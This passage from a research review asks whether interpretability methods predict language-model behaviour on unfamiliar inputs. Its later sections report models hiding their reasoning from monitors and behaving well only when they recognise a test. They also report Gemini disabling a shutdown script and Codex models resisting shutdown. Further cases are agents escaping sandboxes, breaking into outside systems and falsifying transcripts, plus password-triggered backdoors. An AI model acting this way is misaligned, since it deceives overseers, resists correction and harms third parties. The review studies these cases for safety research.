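Each model gives its answer at a marker after the last bracket. The researchers used only familiar strings to measure how strongly each head attends from that marker to each bracket. They call a position a violation if the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones up to that point. In `())(()`, only the third position is a violation.

A head tracks violations if its attention separates them from the other positions, for example by giving the third bracket a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.1 each. The reverse pattern, with less attention on violations, also counts. The researchers call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position. A model needs information about violations to apply the nesting rule but not to count brackets, so they expected models with hierarchical heads to follow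 the nesting rule.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head classified most of the unfamiliar strings as invalid. Of all the models that did this, 68% had a hierarchical head. One-layer models had no hierarchical heads and never learned the nesting rule.

The researchers also tested forecasts for models left out when fitting the predictors. The table gives AUC-ROC scores for identifying models that follow the nesting rule. The attention statistics are simple measurements, such as the largest weight, that don't refer to violations.

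| Basis of the forecast | Similar models available | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If other models with the same settings are available, their behaviour predicts the new model's behaviour better than its internals do. Attention helps when the settings are new. The simple statistics predicted slightly better than the heads that people can interpret, so understanding the pattern did not improve accuracy here.

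The second population consists of 79 language models that turn statements into questions. Each has about 19 million weights, and they differ essentially only in their random seeds. A model given "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" should produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary correctly gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

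In 59 of the models, an early attention head attended substantially to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences. About 76% of these models favoured the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences. The reported figures imply that about 40% of the other 20 models also favoured it, so the presence of such a head helps predict which rule a model will favour, but far from conclusively.

These experiments show that a model's internals on familiar inputs contain information about its behaviour on unfamiliar ones. But anyone who has already thought of the two rules can more easily find out which one the model follows by running it on a few sentences or strings where the rules disagree.

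### When a predictive head works against the rule

The bracket models have two main types of hierarchical heads. Violation-detecting heads always attend to violations. Sign-matching heads attend to violations if the string ends on one, and to the other positions if it doesn't. Both types are associated with the nesting rule.

To test whether the models use these patterns, the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly and compared models grouped by what their heads do on unfamiliar strings. Models with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less, as expected. Models with sign-matching heads followed it more, so those heads had been suppressing the rule even though their presence predicts that a model will follow it. Ablating one head at a time gave the same result.

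Tests on familiar strings gave almost no sign of this. Ablation reduced accuracy on those strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on accuracy for familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of just 0.24. The models may have backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones.

Some heads also changed type between familiar and unfamiliar strings. Every unfamiliar string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so it never ends on a violation, and a sign-matching head should attend to positions without violations. But 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to violations on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers grouped models by how their heads behaved on familiar strings, ablating heads of either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. They therefore couldn't have identified which heads weakened the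 rule from familiar strings alone.

In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average. The reversal is therefore not a general result, but in these models too, the heads predicted which rule a model followed with no sign that the model relied on them to follow it.

### Testing whether a model computes the right intermediate value

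In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model would answer a prompt correctly. They found out how the model solved a task when it succeeded, then checked whether it worked the same way on a new prompt.

In one of their tasks, PriceTag, the model must say whether an item's price falls within a range. A simple algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, then answers "yes" if both are true. To locate the result of one check inside the model, the researchers use interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. Suppose prompt A gives a $5 item and a range of $3 to $8, and prompt B gives a $2 item and a range of $4 to $9. The researchers copy part of the activations from the run on B into the run on A. If that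 part stores whether the price is above the lower bound, the model's answer to A should change from "yes" to "no".

The part they replace is a set of directions, the rows of a matrix Q. If r_A and r_B are the activations on the two prompts, the new activation is

r_new = (I − QᵀQ)r_A + QᵀQr_B.

This takes the component along the chosen directions from B and everything else from A. With r_A = (2, 5), r_B = (−1, 7) and the single direction (1, 0), the result is (−1, 5). A training procedure adjusts Q so that the model's answers match the algorithm's on as many pairs of prompts as possible.

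Counterfactual simulation then uses these directions to predict whether the model will answer a new prompt correctly. It copies the component from the new prompt into k familiar prompts that the model answered correctly, and uses the algorithm to calculate what each answer should become. The score is the share of the k answers that match these expected answers. Suppose a new prompt gives prices in lira and the item is too cheap. If copying the component changes nine out of ten "yes" answers to "no", the score is 0.9 and the model will probably answer the new prompt correctly. If the unfamiliar currency has disrupted the comparison, fewer answers should change as expected.

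Value probing needs fewer runs. A linear classifier learns to recognise the variable's possible values, such as true and false, from the same directions. The score is the probability that the classifier assigns to the most likely value. A score of 98% suggests that the model has computed the value cleanly, while 55% suggests that it hasn't and may answer wrongly. Unlike an ordinary probe for correctness, this classifier doesn't need examples of wrong answers.

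### Results on changed prompts

Huang and colleagues used five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct: PriceTag, completing a sentence with the right name (described in the section on circuits), factual recall (RAVEL), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), and an instruction-following task (UnlearnHP). They compared their methods with the model's confidence, measured by its output token probabilities, and with ordinary probes trained on right and wrong answers. To make prompts unfamiliar, they changed details that shouldn't affect the answer.

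The table gives AUC-ROC scores for one change to each task. The confidence scores are for the best of four versions.

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe on last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names, different language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Factual recall, different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
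| MMLU, added distractor | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was only occasionally competitive. On familiar prompts, the ordinary probe often matched or beat counterfactual simulation. It scored 0.955 on PriceTag, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation, but its score fell to 0.627 when the currency changed.

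The method requires knowing at least part of the correct algorithm and where the model stores its variables. For PriceTag and UnlearnHP, the scores in the table also depend on knowing how to find the answer in the model's reply. A version that compares only the first few tokens scored 0.624 on PriceTag, no better than confidence. On familiar MMLU questions, where the subjects have little in common except the multiple-choice format, confidence did better than counterfactual simulation.

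For a task as simple as PriceTag, a person who knows the algorithm could check the model's answer without this method by working out the right answer. The method is more useful for factual recall, where the researchers know roughly how the model looks up a fact but may not know the fact. Even then, it predicts only whether an answer will be correct, not what a wrong answer would be, and it takes k times as many runs as getting the answer.

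### Does a forecast need a causal mechanism?

Huang and colleagues found that the most reliable predictors were features the model uses to produce its answers. But in the bracket models, heads that suppressed the nesting rule still predicted it.

The difference probably comes from what each group could compare. The group with 270 models could use a pattern that merely accompanies a rule, as long as it also does so in new models. Huang and colleagues had one model and many features that distinguished right from wrong answers on familiar prompts. Most of these features stopped working when the prompts changed, and the group couldn't tell which would fail from the familiar prompts alone. Knowing which features the model uses gave them a reason to trust some more than others.

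A feature that affects the output doesn't necessarily predict whether the output will be correct either. Some features in early layers had strong effects on the output but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

### Does a consistent circuit mean consistent answers?

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) proposes checking whether a model uses the same circuit throughout a task. For each type of problem in the task, the method ablates each connection in the network and measures how much performance falls. It then calculates the rank correlation between these drops for each pair of problem types. Circuit stability is the average of these correlations.

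Sun divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits, from one to eight, in each of the two numbers. In Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, the circuits fell into about five families. Problems with a longer first number were in a different family from those with a longer second number, although the order doesn't affect the sum. Swapping the two lengths changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some cases.

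Another experiment tested Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on logical expressions. In expressions that contain only "not" and a truth value, adding brackets doesn't change the answer, but the model used different circuits when there were brackets, and its accuracy fell by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the answer. The model again used different circuits, but its accuracy stayed about the same. A change of circuit is therefore a warning only if the forecaster knows that both types of problem call for the same method.

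Measuring these circuits also requires running the model on every type of problem and knowing the correct answers, so the differences in accuracy could be measured directly from the same examples. Sun's results connect circuits with generalisation, but they don't show that the circuit for short numbers can be used to predict errors on long ones.

### A failure predicted from attention

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out how many characters are already on the line, how many more will fit, and how long the next word is. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the line has reached 42. A space and "tin" would bring it to 46, but a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model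 should start a new line before "aluminum".

The model represents the character count as a position along a curve in its activations. Attention heads compare this position with a similar representation of the line width, and each responds most strongly when the difference is within a particular range. Together, these heads estimate how much space is left on the line. Replacing the activations for one count with the average activations for another changed whether the model started a new line.

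Gurnee and colleagues inspected the attention patterns and found character sequences that draw the heads' attention and disrupt the count. They compare these sequences to visual illusions. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* cites this as a case of researchers using a causal explanation to propose a specific failure. Like the repeated names that caused mistakes in GPT-2 small, the illusions show which kinds of input will cause errors but not how common such errors are in ordinary text.

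The mechanism may be unusually easy to interpret because line breaking is common in training data and the model does it well. Even so, the researchers made little progress when they first tried patching and probing without an attribution graph. They later realised they had trained probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly.

### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest from the same year. An entrant's program receives a competition-level mathematics problem and a model that solves it, and has to predict whether the model will still succeed when the problem is rewritten. Some rewrites rename variables, add typing errors or include irrelevant information. Others make the problem impossible, so the right response is that it has no solution.

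The organisers reported 58% accuracy for a simple probe and 69% for a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while reasoning, where guessing would score 50%. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues found in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) that the probe's score came mostly from picking the best layer after seeing the results. The average layer scored 50.1%, and choosing the layer using separate data gave 55.2%.

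The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December. In November, Ishraq and colleagues published results for their entry, which predicts robustness from difficulty. A probe on each small model's activations estimates how long a reference model would reason about the problem. If the estimate is short, the entry predicts that the small model's answer will survive a rewriting of the problem.

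The probe's forecasts were right for 10 of 14 hidden validation cases in the small-model track and 14 of 21 in the main track. Giving one constant answer per model was right for 9 and 12. The gain is tiny, and the thresholds used information about the hidden cases from earlier submissions. The gap was wider on 34 public examples, where the probe was right for 28, a forecast based on the problem's length for 24, and constant answers for 18. But Ishraq and colleagues had used these examples to decide to count easier problems as more robust.

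The relationship reversed on problems from another collection, MATH. The AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.35, so harder problems were now more robust. This is probably because different rewrites determined the labels. The deciding rewrite was most often an added contradiction for competition problems, while for MATH it was usually a change of setting, which the organisers had applied to 88% of the easiest problems but only 45% of the hardest.

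Ishraq and colleagues also changed one model's activations along the probe's direction, and the model reasoned for just as long as before. They tried this at only one layer and one strength, so the model may still use this information in some other form.

They list twenty hypotheses that failed. One method had an AUC of 0.87 on the public examples but got only 4 of the 14 hidden cases right. Whenever two of the small models had labels for the same public problem, the labels agreed. The labels may therefore reflect how fragile each problem is more than how robustly each model reasons.

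### What would carry over to large models?

Training hundreds of copies is feasible for bracket models, which have at most about 153,000 weights, but not for the largest language models. A developer could look for patterns in smaller models instead, but those patterns might not hold for larger ones, since the bracket forecasts became less accurate when the training settings changed. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* adds that individual heads matter less in larger models, and that researchers seldom know which rules a model might be following unless the task is artificial.

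Counterfactual simulation needs only one model and already works on a model with 8 billion weights. It could plausibly help determine whether a model has correctly carried out a well-understood step in a larger task, such as comparing two quantities. It is harder to see how it would apply to open-ended behaviour such as deception, because there is no agreed algorithm to check against.

The work on line breaking shows that researchers can understand a mechanism in a commercial model well enough to find inputs that disrupt it. Doing so required a detailed study of one narrow skill, and a large model has many skills.

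Any such forecast also needs testing on more than one kind of unfamiliar input. If Ishraq and colleagues had tested their probe only on competition problems, they would have had no evidence that the relationship it relies on can reverse.

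## Does looking inside a model predict more than testing it from outside?

On small, well-defined tasks, methods that look inside a model have predicted its behaviour better than testing from outside in some experiments and worse in others. Developers of large models mostly want to predict behaviour that is rarer and more harmful than what those experiments covered.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from outputs alone

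A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts and then release it to users who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forecast behaviour that never appeared in the test, without looking inside the model.

They start from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour. A model may refuse a prompt in every test and still have a one-in-a-million chance of complying. Most of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so the method estimates how high these will go as the number of prompts grows:

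1. Convert each prompt's probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test. For each, find S, the share of prompts that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected after release, and convert the score back into a probability, Q(n).

The result is a power law,

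−ln Q(n) = c·n^(−k),

where k = −1/a and c = e^(b/a). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums, gives a reason to expect this pattern for many distributions, though not for all.

Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a probability above 2 × 10⁻⁹ of producing a behaviour, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. If Q is this threshold probability, −ln Q is 20 in the first case and 10 in the second, so it halves with each tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast for −ln Q is then 5 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 2.5 for the worst of 100,000. These values correspond to probabilities of 0.7% and 8%, even though the behaviour practically never occurred in the test.

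Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models, using prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They also tested whether different system prompts would lead a model to choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. Their method fits a line to the top ten scores, and they compared it with one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

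| Quantity forecast | Line through top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a specific harmful reply | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Chance of at least one such reply (1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of prompts likely to elicit a key word from it (1,000 test prompts) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been very far off. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution.

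The second row matters because small risks add up. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%.

The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the tests. Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would require extrapolating a thousand times further. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes a single run. To estimate the chance of getting any useful instructions, Jones and colleagues had to sample at least 100 replies to each prompt. In that smaller experiment, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half 75% of the time.

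The outside method already works on whole sentences from commercial models, whereas the white-box estimates of rare outputs described earlier covered single tokens from models with at most four layers. These results don't show whether outside methods are more accurate.

### Inputs that nobody tried

Extending the line assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when this is false, for example because attackers adapt to the model. The method would also miss a model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain password. If no test prompt contained the password, every one could have a probability near zero, and the ten highest probabilities wouldn't reveal what the password does.

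Developers can search for bad prompts instead of drawing prompts at random. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can still miss the dangerous ones, or find some too rare to ever come up in use.

In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for looking inside models because developers can now discover a jailbreak only by trying it, whereas seeing a model's internals might let them block all jailbreaks systematically. This is still a hope, and Barez and colleagues say it isn't clear that current white-box methods can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss.

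### Models that recognise a test

The clearest case of an internal method correcting an outside test is Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them.

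Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. More realistic tests might have revealed the same thing, but they are hard to write, partly because the model can recognise text written by a language model.

The 8% is not a forecast of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The direction might have been related to misbehaviour as well as to tests, though Nanda and colleagues doubt this. Subtracting any of several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to attempt blackmail in the test scenarios, so the result depends on which direction researchers subtract.

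### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the most useful ways to test it from outside, but this method may be getting less reliable. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

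This is partly why Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. It used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, including detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.

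One of Anthropic's newer tools translates activations into ordinary language (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). It uses two copies of a model, trained together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild it from the description. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction.

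During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used these descriptions to find cases in which the model took a situation to be a test but didn't mention this in its output. They confirmed their findings with other methods. They also ran a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with the tool did better than the baselines and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

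The essay *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the first copy can invent thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description. Because the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, these are serious problems for a monitor that has to work without a second method to check it. They matter less in an audit, where researchers can treat a description as a lead and test it.

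### When simpler methods are enough

Outside methods are sometimes enough to explain a model's behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down by disabling the shutdown script. The model was solving a series of maths problems and had been warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all.

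The team read Gemini's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. They therefore predicted that the resistance would stop if the prompt clearly gave the shutdown priority. With that change, Gemini always complied. The team didn't need to look at the activations, which would have been expensive for such a large model. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted even when the prompt clearly gave the shutdown priority.

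Partly because of cases like this, the DeepMind team moved away in 2025 from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda and colleagues now recommend choosing a practical task with a measurable result, trying the simplest methods first, and developing new ones only if those fail. The task might be to find a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model, or to predict which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

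Their two main reasons are that progress towards full reverse-engineering had disappointed them and that most existing techniques struggle with large models that use tools and reason at length. They had also spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations. They learned little from this about whether the autoencoders were useful, and more from practical tests such as the comparisons with plain probes described earlier.

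Even a practical task can be misleading. Nanda and colleagues note that in one exercise on finding hidden goals, the researchers had a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents. Some of their solutions were therefore essentially a sophisticated text search, which might not work on a model whose goal arose by accident.

One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that this approach steers people away from deep discoveries, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for, let alone within ten years. Another commenter answered that most progress comes from modest improvements. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think that too many already do.

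*The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that comparisons with outside methods favour methods that score well over methods that produce understanding. The comparison is fair if the only goal is a forecast today, because a method that takes more work and predicts no better is of no use. It is less fair as a guide to which research to fund, since an internal method that now predicts worse than reading the model's written reasoning could become necessary if models stop writing their reasoning down.

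### Can anyone hold a complete explanation?

Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, doubts that full explanations are possible. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he points out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, whereas an explanation a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the model could probably be far smaller. A shorter explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

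Hendrycks adds that the field has a poor record. For example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components that seemed to handle one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, but the explanation worked less well after a slight change in the task's format.

One reply is that a useful prediction doesn't require a complete explanation. Anthropic's researchers showed that Sonnet 4.5's test score was misleading, even though they understood little about how it recognised tests. This reply is weaker for rare failures, which may depend on details that a partial explanation leaves out.

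Hendrycks accepts looking inside models, but he favours studying patterns of activity across many neurons over studying individual neurons and circuits, much as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules. The Sonnet 4.5 result supports this approach, because the researchers used one direction in the activations and no circuit.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead replies that only an algorithm needs to read the explanation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (ARC, 2026), one researcher's account of the center's plans, uses AlphaZero as an example. AlphaZero learned entirely by playing against itself, so the rules of its games, the training program and a random seed fully describe its weights. A short description therefore doesn't imply that a small network could play as well. But using this description to predict a move would mean repeating the training, so ARC suggests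 adding longer descriptions that take less time to use. A language model probably has no comparably short description, because the description would have to include its training text.

The best argument for ARC's approach is that its estimates, unlike tail extrapolation, don't assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour, so a model couldn't distort them just by behaving well in tests. ARC would still sample users' prompts to learn what users ask, because training that rewards looking good shapes the model's weights but not the prompts.

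Cryptography poses a problem for any method that starts from finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that someone reading its code could learn nothing, in any practical amount of time, that they couldn't learn by running it. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, looking inside would predict no more than testing from outside. ARC therefore wants to watch the training and record each structure as it forms.

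So far this is mostly a plan. According to the same account, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning such structure into a better estimate, and continued failure would be a "huge red flag".

### Explaining an incident and predicting one

An investigator explaining an incident already knows what went wrong and where to look, while a forecaster has to give a warning beforehand without too many false alarms. Two sets of incidents in 2026 show this difference.

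In July, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped the closed environments meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, which spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and said it might have missed better forgeries.

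Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's report or in OpenAI's. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, so they couldn't check whether its activations would have given an earlier warning. OpenAI says its monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. If so, an outside method would have given enough warning, and the failure was that OpenAI wasn't using it at the time.

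Anthropic searched transcripts and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had connected the models to the internet, although they had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

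Lindsey argues that such investigations often depend on what a model was thinking when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability. Internal methods may well help answer it, but only after an outside search has found the right transcripts.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and notes that the company had described both in earlier reports on its models. Those reports gave a reason to expect trouble of this kind. But a forecaster could not have predicted these particular break-ins without also knowing that the tests had a live internet connection, which no study of the weights could have revealed.
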